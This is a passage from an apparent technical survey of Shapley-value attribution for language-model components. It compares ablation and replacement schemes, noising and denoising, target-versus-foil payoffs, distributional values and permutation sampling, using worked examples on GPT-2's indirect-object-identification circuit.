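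These results are weak evidence about the Shapley value itself. *Circuit Fingerprints* doesn't report how well the circuits would do with simpler weights, such as a third for each input. Its payoff also depends only on the head's output, not on what later components do with that output. Because the method divides credit in stages, as Deep SHAP does, the edge scores aren't the Shapley values of a game whose players are the edges.

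### What replaces an absent feature

The second decision caused a dispute in feature attribution before it came up for components. Merrick and Taly (2019) illustrate it in *The Explanation Game* with a moving company that screens applicants. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. One model recommends every man, and another recommends only men who lift well. Both models output 1 for a man who lifts well, and two features, being male and lifting well, share the credit.

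| Replacement for an absent feature | Every man: male | Every man: lifting | Men who lift: male | Men who lift: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from applicants who match the known features | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Taken from a random applicant | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Each feature taken from a different random applicant | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| All values equally likely | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

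Each row contains exact Shapley values, which satisfy the axioms for that row's game. The top row follows the definition of SHAP. It gives lifting half the credit even though the first model ignores lifting. Everyone in this population who lifts well is a man, so learning that an applicant lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1. In practice, KernelSHAP, the usual algorithm for SHAP, estimates the values in the second row.

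Merrick and Taly explain most of these differences by breaking the games into simpler ones with a single reference input. For an input $x$ and a reference $r$, the payoff $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ come from $x$ and the others from $r$, minus its output for $r$. In the example of the model that recommends men who lift well, $x$ is a man who lifts well. If the reference is a woman who doesn't lift well, the two features receive 0.5 each. If it is a man who doesn't, lifting receives all the credit, and if it is a man who does, both features receive 0. Weighting these three results by 10%, 40% and 50% gives the 0.05 and 0.45 in the second row. The model treats the two features alike, so the unequal credit comes entirely from the mix of applicants. The conditional rule in the top row doesn't break up in this way, because each known feature changes which applicants are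 included.

An unused feature can receive credit without violating the null player axiom because, as Sundararajan and Najmi point out, the axioms apply to the payoff $v$, not the model $f$. In their example, $f$ is $y^2$ and the input has $x = 5$ and $y = 5$. This combination is very rare, and in the rest of the data $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2. With $y$ as the only player, its credit is 22.5. If $x$ is also a player, each receives 11.25, because knowing that $x$ is 5 reveals that $y$ is 5.

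The same thing happened when Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on real records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional rule still credited the other seven. If a little noise were added so that no two patients shared a value for any feature, each feature alone would identify the patient, and all ten would receive equal credit. With a fixed reference input, the seven unused features received 0.

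Sundararajan and Najmi prove a uniqueness theorem for the fixed-reference method, which they call Baseline Shapley. The theorem's axioms apply to the model itself. For example, a feature the model doesn't use must receive 0, and changing a feature's units mustn't change its credit. This improves on the earlier theorem, which they call "inapplicable" to the choice between these methods. But the new theorem takes the reference as given, and different references lead to different credits, as in the moving company example.

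### The objection to both kinds of absence

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and independent replacement a catch-22. Conditional replacement credits features the model doesn't use and requires a separate distribution for every subset of features. Independent replacement avoids both problems but runs the model on inputs that can't occur. Suppose the third feature in a data set is always the product of the other two. Replacing it alone gives a combination that the model never saw in training, and the output there may have little to do with how the model treats real data. Slack and others, whom Kumar and colleagues cite, exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP uses, so the explanations look fair.

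Conditional replacement gives credit to features the model doesn't use, and its defenders want some of that credit. For example, a lender's model may ignore race but use a variable that closely tracks it, and an auditor may want to see that in the credits. Defenders of fixed references accept that the credits depend on the reference and recommend choosing one that suits the question. For a rejected loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a reference with the same age and other unchangeable features, so that all the credit goes to features the applicant could change. This choice makes the credits more useful, but combining the applicant's values with the reference's can still produce impossible inputs.

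In another reply, Frye and colleagues use causal knowledge to allow only joining orders in which causes come before their effects. A duplicate that is merely an effect of another feature then receives no credit and doesn't change any other feature's credit. This method gives up the symmetry axiom. Kumar and colleagues also object that the credits now depend on how much the researcher knows about causes.

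*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raises a different problem, for functions with yes-or-no features. It calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output, and it proves that an irrelevant feature can receive more credit than a relevant one. Even a simple function can give an irrelevant feature some credit. Suppose the output is 1 unless $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, and both features are 1 in the input being explained. Then $x_1$ alone guarantees the output, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. If all values of an absent feature are equally likely, the Shapley values are 3/8 for $x_1$ and −1/8 for $x_2$. This counts against the Shapley value only if credit is supposed to measure relevance in this sense. The function does use $x_2$ when $x_1$ is 0, and the Shapley value includes such cases by design.

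Conditional replacement is a poor choice for a network's components. A head's output is a long vector that is practically unique to its prompt, so knowing one head's output would usually reveal the whole prompt. All heads would then receive equal credit, as with the noisy diabetes data. Researchers instead overwrite a head's output with some value, so the objection about impossible inputs applies to their experiments too.

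### What replaces an absent component

Five replacements are common.

| Ablation | What replaces the component's output |
|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros |
| Mean | The component's average output over a set of prompts |
| Resampled | Its output on another prompt drawn at random |
| Patched | Its output on a corrupted version of the same prompt |
| Optimal | The constant that changes the model's predictions least |

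*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes a head's output as an average plus a deviation that depends on the prompt. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation removes both. Suppose a head writes directly to the logits and adds 3 to the logit difference on the clean prompt, 1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 on average. Its Shapley value is 3 under zero ablation, 1 under mean ablation and 2 when its output is patched from the corrupted prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component, so a credit of 3 is hard to defend unless the head's average contribution is of interest.

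Li and Janson developed optimal ablation because a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes what the component had computed about the prompt, and it can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. A spoofed model may treat the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive a mixture of signals that never occurred in training. Li and Janson argue that a component's importance should reflect only the deletion. They therefore replace the component's output with the constant

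$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

where $M(X)$ is the full model's prediction, $M_A(X, a)$ is the prediction with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. They start from the component's mean output and improve the constant by gradient descent. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss. A random replacement has the average loss of the constants it draws, which can't be below the loss of the best one.

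On IOI in GPT-2 small, for the median head or MLP layer, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation. Li and Janson attribute the extra loss to spoofing, since none of these replacements contains information about the prompt. Patching limits spoofing because the corrupted prompt shares most of its words with the clean one. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was closest to patching's, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

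Patching also requires someone to design suitable corrupted prompts for each task, and the patched value can contain useful information about the clean prompt. Optimal ablation avoids both problems. In circuits of 1,000 edges, it gave a loss 32% lower than patching and 62% lower than mean ablation. But its constants are fitted to give low loss, so these percentages don't show that the resulting circuits are closer to what the model does.

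Li and Janson also compared circuits found by automated search with circuits that researchers had found by hand. Under the other ablation methods, the searches found smaller circuits whose loss was 84–85% lower than that of the hand-made IOI circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of equal size was only 29% better. If the hand-made circuit contains the components that matter, most of its apparent failure under the other methods was due to the values used to replace the ablated components. However, Wang and colleagues, who found the circuit, don't claim that it is complete.

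Optimal ablation is also awkward for a game with many coalitions. The best constants depend on which other components are absent, so Li and Janson fit them while searching for the circuit. Nobody can refit them for every coalition of 144 heads. A researcher could fix one constant per head in advance, but constants fitted to an otherwise intact model may work badly when most heads are missing. Mueller and colleagues computed their constants beforehand, one component at a time. In their benchmark, patching led to better circuits than mean or optimal ablation, which scored about the same as each other. This test is closer to what estimating Shapley values would require, though it doesn't cover jointly fitted constants.

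In other work, how much the choice of ablation method matters seems to depend on the size of the effect. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the highest scores for a given domain. Patching the language neurons reduced accuracy by 19.6 percentage points on language tasks and by 0.4 on other tasks. In all four domains tested, neurons mattered more for their own domain than for others, whether they were ablated by patching, mean ablation or zero ablation. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of corrupting sequences for a protein model and found that the choice affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it revealed.

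Smaller effects are less reliable because they can depend on the ablation method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits worked slightly better on the band of inputs they came from than on other bands. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling but in none under mean ablation, and there was no advantage under zero ablation. Zero ablation can also favour the wrong heads. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) used zero ablation to compare a proposed circuit with another set of heads in a Llama model. On several languages, the other set preserved accuracy best when everything else was ablated, although removing that set did much less harm than removing the circuit. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), a circuit needs more components to perform well under zero ablation than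 under mean ablation.

### Removing, adding and the two directions of patching

In a fixed game, an experimenter gets the same Shapley values by starting with every head ablated and restoring them one by one as by starting with the intact model and ablating them one by one. If heads leave the four-head game in the order A, B, C, the payoff falls by 0, then 4, then 1.5. Each drop is that head's marginal contribution when the heads join in the order C, B, A. Every leaving order is a joining order in reverse, so the averages over all orders are equal.

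Noising and denoising define different games. In the noising game, the model runs on the clean prompt. Heads outside the coalition are given their outputs from the corrupted run, and heads inside it compute from whatever reaches them. In the denoising game, the model runs on the corrupted prompt. Heads inside the coalition are given their saved clean outputs, and heads outside it compute from whatever reaches them. With the IOI pair, the empty coalition gives the corrupted prompt's logit difference in both games, and the full coalition gives the clean prompt's. The payoffs for other coalitions can differ between the games because an unpatched head reacts to changes in earlier layers.

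Suppose an early head E outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A later head L reads E's output and a second signal, which comes directly from the prompt and is also 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. L outputs 1 only if both signals are 1, and the payoff is L's output.

| Heads present | Noising payoff | Denoising payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| E only | 0 | 0 |
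| L only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the noising game, both heads are necessary, so each receives 0.5. In the denoising game, L has its saved output of 1 whatever E does, so L receives 1 and E is a null player. If L needs only one of its two signals, the results are reversed, so L receives 1 in the noising game and each head receives 0.5 in the denoising game.

The difference disappears if the experimenter freezes every head, using clean outputs for those in the coalition and corrupted outputs for the rest. But E would then get no credit in either game, because it affects the payoff only through L. The usual test of a circuit evaluates one coalition of a noising-type game, so credits from a denoising game may predict poorly whether a circuit will pass it.

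Reference values matter in denoising too. Li and Janson corrupted the subject of factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" in GPT-2 XL, then restored clean activations in groups of five attention layers at the last token. When they corrupted the subject with random noise, the best group recovered 20.2% of the lost probability of the right answer. When they replaced the subject with an optimal constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 7.0% after random noise and 1.7% after the optimal constant, so the constant made the important layers easier to tell from the rest.

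### Attention flow

A method can produce genuine Shapley values that explain little about a model's answer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that attention flow is a Shapley value. Attention flow treats attention weights as the capacities of connections between tokens in successive layers and calculates the maximum flow through the network. The players are the tokens in one layer, and a coalition's payoff is the flow that passes through its members.

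Ethayarajh and Jurafsky calculate the flow once, with all players present, and do not recalculate it for each coalition. Blocking a player therefore removes exactly its own outflow, whichever other players remain. Because this marginal contribution is the same in every joining order, it is the player's Shapley value. The players must come from a single layer because blocking one would otherwise change the flow through players in later layers.

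The payoff in this game is the flow, which may not match the effect on the model's output. For example, attention weights alone can't distinguish GPT-2 small's name movers from its negative name movers, although the two have opposite effects on the answer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the total flow reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct.

Any list of numbers gives the Shapley values of some game. If a coalition's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers, each player's Shapley value is its own number. Leave-one-out effects are therefore the Shapley values of some game, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that they generally aren't the Shapley values of the game used to measure them.

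## Choosing the payoff: a target against a foil

Researchers usually score GPT-2 small on IOI by the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". They could instead use the logit for "Mary" alone, its probability, or whether the model ranks it first. Each choice defines a different game over the same heads, and a head that matters in one game can be a null player in another.

### Contrastive explanation

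People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) attributes this finding to Miller, who surveyed over 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Suppose someone asks why a picture shows a certain bird and not a magpie. A good answer mentions the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan. It can leave out features the two birds share, such as the beak, feathers, wings and feet, which makes it easier to give and to follow.

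In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) applied this idea, which they credit to Lipton (1990), to language models. They call the answer to be explained the target and the alternative the foil. In one of their examples, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Methods that explain this word by itself usually give most credit to "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing" but doesn't favor "barking" over "crying" or "walking". The credit goes to "dog" when the foil is "crying" and to "stop" when it is "walking".

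Yin and Neubig tested the approach on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. For example, "Many teenagers were helping" can end with "themselves" but not with "herself", and the deciding word is "teenagers". They wrote rules to find the deciding words in 12 sets of these pairs, then checked whether each method gave those words high scores when applied to GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). Overall, the contrastive methods agreed with the rules better than the ordinary versions, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage was usually larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction.

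The test assumes that a model relies on the same words as a grammarian. It also suits contrastive methods, because each foil differs from its target in exactly the feature being tested. Yin and Neubig therefore also ran a user study, in which people guessed which of two words GPT-2 had given a higher probability. Contrastive explanations significantly improved their guesses.

### The log-odds of two tokens

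When the heads in coalition $S$ are intact and the rest are ablated, let $z_t(S)$ be the target's logit and $z_f(S)$ the foil's. The payoff is

$$v(S) = z_t(S) - z_f(S)$$

The softmax gives the target a probability of $p_t(S) = e^{z_t(S)}/Z(S)$, where $Z(S)$ is the sum of $e^{z_w(S)}$ over every token $w$ in the vocabulary. The foil's probability has the same denominator, so $Z(S)$ cancels:

$$\log \frac{p_t(S)}{p_f(S)} = \log \frac{e^{z_t(S)}}{e^{z_f(S)}} = z_t(S) - z_f(S)$$

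The payoff is therefore the log-odds of the target against the foil. $Z(S)$ varies between coalitions, but it cancels within each one.

In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) report that GPT-2 small assigns 2.2% to "has" and 0.1% to "have" after "A report about the Impressionists". The ratio is 22, and its natural logarithm is about 3.1, the logit difference they report. Both words are unlikely, but the logit difference measures only how much more likely the singular verb is than the plural.

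Kumar and colleagues point out that Shapley values are already contrastive, because they divide the difference between the full coalition's payoff and the empty coalition's. In SHAP, the implicit foil is therefore the model's average output. They object that the model might not produce its average output for any input, in which case nobody would have expected it. In a game over heads, the implicit foil is the fully ablated model. Adding a foil token introduces a second contrast, between two answers.

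There seems to be no formal definition of a "target-foil game" in the literature, so the phrase is best read as describing an ordinary cooperative game with this payoff.

### Crediting the target and the foil separately

By additivity, the Shapley values for a difference of two payoffs are the differences of the Shapley values:

$$\phi_i(z_t - z_f) = \phi_i(z_t) - \phi_i(z_f)$$

Each run of the model on a coalition gives the logits of all tokens, so the same runs provide both terms.

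The four-head game, in which A and B are redundant, shows why it helps to look at both. Its payoff of 5.5 could arise if having at least one of A and B intact raises the target's logit by 4, head C lowers the foil's logit by 1.5, and head D raises both logits by 3.

| Payoff | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's logit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Foil's logit | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
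| Target minus foil | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 5.5 |

When the payoff is the target's logit alone, head D gets the most credit and head C gets none. When the payoff is the target's logit minus the foil's, D gets no credit, and C gets credit for lowering the foil's logit, which helps as much as raising the target's.

Whether it is right to ignore D depends on what else D does. If D raises every logit in the vocabulary by 3, it changes no probability, and its credit of 3 for the target is meaningless. If it raises only the logits of names, it makes the model more likely to answer with a name, which is a real contribution, but not to the choice between Mary and John. The bottom row also doesn't show whether C raises the target's logit or lowers the foil's, so the upper two rows are worth reporting as well.

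Other methods allow the same subtraction. Yin and Neubig erase one word of the prompt and subtract the fall in the foil's score from the fall in the target's. The difference is the word's leave-one-out effect on the contrast. Ferrando and colleagues calculate how much each word adds to the target's logit and subtract what it adds to the foil's. Subtracting scores fails for the gradient norm because it measures the gradient's size and ignores its direction. Yin and Neubig therefore subtract the gradients first and measure the size of the result.

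*Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) computes SHAP values for each class a classifier could choose. To answer "Why P not Q?", it returns the values for both P and Q. A more direct answer is to subtract Q's values from P's, which by additivity gives the SHAP values for P's score minus Q's.

### Which foil

On the IOI prompt, "John" is a demanding foil because the prompt contains both names. With "Sarah" as the foil, a head would get credit for copying either name from the prompt, since this favours "Mary" over any name not in the prompt. With "the" as the foil, a head could get credit just for raising the logits of names.

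Methods can disagree even when the foil is well chosen. When Ferrando and colleagues compared "has" with "have", their method gave credit to "report", the noun that the verb must agree with. Two gradient methods and erasure didn't single out that word and disagreed with each other.

If no single foil stands out, a researcher can average over several, giving each foil $f$ a fixed weight $w_f$ so that the weights sum to 1. Additivity still applies:

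$$\phi_i\Big(z_t - \sum_f w_f z_f\Big) = \phi_i(z_t) - \sum_f w_f\, \phi_i(z_f)$$

Researchers can therefore compute the values for each token once and try different weights afterwards.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) do something similar in *Every Component Is a Lookup* when they credit components for a single token. They subtract the average over the vocabulary, which treats every token as an equally weighted foil. This removes any constant that a component adds to all logits, but most of the foils are words that no reader would consider. For IOI, they replace the average with the repeated name. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) instead projects the model's representation of the input onto a space that separates two classes. It leaves combinations of foils to future work.

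Another option is to compare the target with its strongest rival in each coalition, using the payoff $v(S) = z_t(S) - \max_f z_f(S)$. This margin is positive exactly when the model ranks the target first. However, the strongest rival can change from one coalition to the next, so the margin's Shapley values can no longer be computed from those of the separate tokens.

Suppose that with every head ablated, the logits are 0 for Mary, 3 for John and 2 for Peter. Head X lowers John's logit by 3, and head Y lowers Peter's by 2.

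| Heads intact | Mary minus John | Mary minus Peter | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| X only | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Y only | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against John, X receives 3 and Y receives 0. Against Peter, X receives 0 and Y receives 2. Under the margin, X receives 2 and Y receives 1, and no weighted average of the other two results gives those numbers. The maximum also creates an interaction between the two heads, even though they act on separate logits, because Y has no effect on the margin until X has lowered John's logit. The margin still satisfies the additivity axiom when averaged over prompts, but it can't be divided by token.

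### Probability, accuracy and divergence

A probability is easier to understand than a logit difference, but it responds unevenly to changes in the logits. If only Mary and John are possible answers, Mary's probability is $1/(1+e^{-v})$, where $v$ is the logit difference. The same change in $v$ moves this probability much more when it is near an even split than when it is near 0 or 1.

The accuracy payoff is 1 if the model prefers Mary and 0 otherwise. With this payoff, the credits depend on the fully ablated model's preference. Suppose that model prefers John by either 2 or 5, and the four heads together shift the preference toward Mary by 5.5. The intact model prefers Mary in both cases.

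| Payoff | Logit difference with all heads ablated | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −2 or −5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Probability | −2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Probability | −5 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Accuracy | −2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | −5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0 |

When the logit difference starts at −2, either A or B is enough to get the answer right, so C is a null player for accuracy. When it starts at −5, a right answer also requires C, which then receives two thirds of the credit. The heads change the logits by the same amounts in both cases, so their Shapley values don't change if the payoff is the logit difference.

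Accuracy is still a reasonable payoff for someone who wants to know which heads make the answer right, and that person should care that C is sometimes unnecessary. But accuracy ignores any change too small to alter the answer, so estimating a modest effect requires averaging over many prompts. Tests of a circuit's faithfulness also tend to use the logit difference, and heads chosen for their effect on accuracy may not do well on them.

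The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence needs no target or foil. It measures how far the predictions of the ablated model are from those of the full model, across the whole vocabulary. If $p_w$ is the full model's probability for token $w$ and $p_w(S)$ is the probability under coalition $S$, one can take the negative of the divergence as the payoff:

$$v(S) = -\sum_w p_w \log \frac{p_w}{p_w(S)} = \sum_w p_w \log p_w(S) - \sum_w p_w \log p_w$$

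The last sum is the same for every coalition, so subtracting $v(\emptyset)$ removes it. A head's value is therefore an average of its values for each token's log-probability, weighted by the full model's predictions. On IOI, the right name's average probability is only 49%, so about half the weight would go to other words.

This payoff rewards a head for preserving the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. The intact model has a divergence of 0 from itself, and no coalition can do better, so no head can have a negative leave-one-out effect. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small, which lower the right answer's logit, would count as useful. This payoff suits someone who wants to reproduce the whole prediction, but not someone who wants to know which heads favour Mary over John.

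### Counterfactual inputs

Researchers also call an explanation contrastive when it compares two inputs. *Circuit Fingerprints*, for example, calls the corrupted prompt a "contrastive prompt". In feature attribution, the corresponding method is Counterfactual SHAP (CF-SHAP), which Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) define and build on in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*.

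A counterfactual for an input $x$ is a plausible input $x'$ that is close to $x$ but leads to a different decision. For a rejected loan applicant, it could be a similar applicant whom the model accepts. CF-SHAP keeps SHAP's formula but takes the values of absent features from a set of counterfactuals instead of the training data. Its values add up to the output for $x$ minus the average output for the counterfactuals. They explain why the model treats this applicant differently from similar accepted applicants, rather than from applicants in general.

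A counterfactual input and a foil remove different kinds of credit. Suppose a head always favours Mary over John by 1, perhaps because Mary is the more common name. Under zero ablation, the head gets credit even with John as the foil, but patching from the corrupted prompt removes that credit. Now suppose another head raises all names by 3, but only on the clean prompt. Patching from the corrupted prompt doesn't remove its credit for Mary's logit, but using John as the foil does.

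The usual IOI patching experiment uses both contrasts. If GPT-2 small does as well on the corrupted prompt as on the clean one, the heads' Shapley values add up to about 7.1, which is twice 3.56.

Chen and colleagues give evidence that a second prompt helps. They traced credit backwards from heads in the IOI circuit to the components that feed them, without ablating anything. Components in layer 0 received a lot of credit. On similar prompts with three different names, where nothing needs suppressing, the known circuit heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the feeding components 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the frequency of layer 0 components barely changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that layer 0 components act like a constant present on every prompt.

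Albini and colleagues also changed the payoff of CF-SHAP from the model's score to its yes-or-no decision. In their example, the model outputs yes if $x_1$ is 1 and either $x_2$ is 1 or both $x_3$ and $x_4$ are 1. The input has all six features set to 1, and the counterfactual changes the first five to 0. The Shapley values for $x_1$ through $x_6$ are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12, 0 and 0. Crediting every changed feature equally would give 1/5 to each of the first five, including $x_5$, which the model doesn't use.

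They prove that the two methods agree under certain conditions, chiefly that the counterfactual changes as few features as possible. Undoing any one of those changes then restores the original decision, so the changed features are interchangeable, like redundant heads, and share the credit equally. Like accuracy, a payoff based on the decision is unaffected by score changes that don't cross the threshold.

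### Flips between answers

A Shapley value is an average, so it can be zero even for a player that often changes the payoff. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values*, give the example of a two-player game whose payoff is 1 if exactly one player is present and 0 otherwise. Each player adds 1 when it joins first and subtracts 1 when it joins last, so both Shapley values are 0 even though each player changes the payoff every time it joins.

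Their solution is to make the payoff a random answer instead of a number. For a language model, they would proceed as follows.

1. Draw a random coalition with the Shapley weights, and obtain the model's logits with and without player $i$.
2. Add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and take the token with the highest result. This picks every token with exactly its softmax probability. The noise is the same with and without player $i$.
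3. Record whether the answer changes when $i$ joins, and from which token to which.

The result, a distributional value, is a table of probabilities. One entry might be the probability that a head changes the answer from John to Mary, and another the probability that it changes the answer from Mary to John. The probability of any change at all measures a player's overall importance, and it is 1 for both players in the example above. Franceschi and colleagues derive a formula for the entries, so computing them doesn't require sampling the noise.

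Ordinary Shapley values can be calculated from distributional values. The probability of changing to Mary, minus the probability of changing away from Mary, is the Shapley value for Mary's probability. The additional information in distributional values can change how features rank. On the Iris data set, which has three kinds of flower, the two approaches ranked the features differently for around 80% of the training examples. The top feature differed in about a third of those cases.

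Subtracting one class's ordinary Shapley values from another's gives the Shapley values for the difference between the two class probabilities. This provides a contrastive statement, although Franceschi and colleagues argue that there is no obvious way to obtain one from the ordinary values of each class. Their stronger point is that effects can cancel out in a subtraction, as in any average, and that someone has to choose the foil in advance, whereas a distributional value covers every pair of answers.

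They also used these probabilities to study gender stereotypes, with about a hundred candidate words to complete sentences such as "He works as a" and "She works as a". Changing the subject from male to female changed GPT-2's answer with probability 0.80, most often from "pilot" to "nurse". For the larger GPT-2 XL the probability was 0.46.

The flip probabilities can depend on how the noise is shared, even when each coalition's own probabilities are correct, contrary to what Franceschi and colleagues state. Suppose a head changes an even split between Mary and John into an even split between Mary and Peter. With Gumbel noise, the answer changes with probability 2/3. If we instead draw a single random number between 0 and 1 and pick Mary whenever it is below 1/2, both splits are still correct, but the answer changes with probability 1/2. The ordinary Shapley value does not depend on how the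 noise is shared.

### A contest between opposing players

In all of these games, the players form coalitions. The target and the foil compete for probability, but they are not players. By contrast, Gaubert and Vlassopoulos (2025), in *Relu and softplus neural nets as zero-sum turn-based games*, describe a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The game runs backwards through a network of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

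Suppose a neuron outputs $\text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$, with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, so its output is 5. The players are called Max and Min.

1. Max starts at the output and can stop, for a payoff of 0, or continue.
2. If Max continues, chance selects an input in proportion to the size of its weight, so $x_1$ has a probability of 2/3 and $x_2$ has 1/3. All later payoffs are multiplied by 3, the sum of the weights' sizes.
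3. A positive weight leaves the turn with Max, and a negative weight passes it to Min.
4. The player whose turn it is collects the value of the input from the other.

If Max continues, the expected payoff is $3 \times (\tfrac{2}{3} \times 3 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1) = 5$, which is the neuron's output. If $x_2$ were 7, the expected payoff from continuing would be −1, so Max would stop and the output would be 0. In a deeper network, the players face the same choice at every neuron, and continuing past a neuron adds its bias to the payoff. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos prove that the game's value under optimal play equals the network's output.

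*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) adapts this game to feature attribution. It counts how often optimal play reaches each input, weighted by the multipliers along the way. Max reaches $x_1$ with a weight of 3 × 2/3 = 2, and Min reaches $x_2$ with a weight of 1. Max's weight minus Min's is 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, and these differences form the gradient of the output. The paper proves that this holds for ReLU networks in general.

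A second version of the game recovers layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the neurons of each earlier layer in proportion to their contributions. Players now choose their own route and get a bonus for spreading their choices, which leads them to pick each route in proportion to its contribution. The resulting variant of LRP multiplies positive contributions by a number α and negative ones by β, with α − β = 1 in the standard case. The methods give different answers for the neuron above.

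| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Shapley value, absent inputs set to 0 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 5 |

The Shapley value for $x_2$ is small because when $x_1$ is absent, the output is already 0 and $x_2$ does no harm. The backward games never include that case and instead follow the calculation that the intact network performed.

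A backward game can show which component the network is using, whereas a coalition game gives an idle backup as much credit as the component it would replace. Suppose neuron $a$ outputs 1, a backup neuron outputs $b = \text{ReLU}(1 - 2a)$, and the network outputs $a + b$. Then $b$ is 0 while $a$ is intact and becomes 1 if $a$ is ablated to 0. With $a$ and $b$ as the players in a coalition game, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. In the backward game, a player who reaches $b$ stops there, so all the credit goes to $a$. But the backward game doesn't show that the output would survive without $a$.

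*Playing the Network Backward* treats the routes as more informative than the scores they produce. In its experiments, randomizing a vision transformer's weights left the maps of important pixels similar to the originals (rank correlation 0.45), but the routes differed about as much as those of unrelated random networks. Two heatmaps can therefore look alike even when the calculations behind them have little in common.

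One tuned version of the game placed 71% of its credit inside the outline of the object in the picture, compared with 64% for the best existing method. But it was worse than an LRP method at identifying the pixels the model relied on, since removing its highest-ranked pixels hurt the model's prediction less than removing those the LRP method chose.

The exact results also hold only for ReLU networks. For a transformer, the method has to hold the attention weights fixed, so it doesn't explain why a head attends to "Mary". That is a serious gap for IOI, where the S-inhibition heads work by changing the name movers' attention. Max and Min also compete over a single output, with the turn passing between them whenever a weight is negative, so they don't represent Mary and John.

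## Computing and estimating the values

The games so far were small enough to work out by hand. A game over the 144 heads of GPT-2 small has about $2 \times 10^{43}$ coalitions, and a computer testing a million per second would need about $7 \times 10^{29}$ years to test them all. For games of this size, researchers have to estimate the Shapley values from a random sample of runs or from gradients.

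### Sampling joining orders

The Shapley value is an average over all joining orders, so averaging over a random sample of orders estimates it. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, call this method PermutationSHAP and trace it to Castro and colleagues and to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. For attention heads, it works as follows.

1. Run the model with every head ablated and record the payoff.
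2. Put the 144 heads in a random order.
3. Restore the heads one at a time in that order, running the model after each. The change in payoff is that head's marginal contribution.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each head's marginal contributions.

One order takes 145 runs per prompt and gives one marginal contribution for every head. Sampling each of the 144 heads separately would take two runs per head, or 288. The estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over repeated samples. The contributions in each order sum to the full payoff, so the estimates do too, however many orders are sampled.

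In the four-head game, A contributes 4 in the half of the orders where it joins before B and 0 in the rest, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 2 around its Shapley value of 2. The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of orders sampled. For A, 400 orders give a standard error of 0.1, and halving that would take 1,600. C contributes 1.5 in every order, so a single order gives its exact value.

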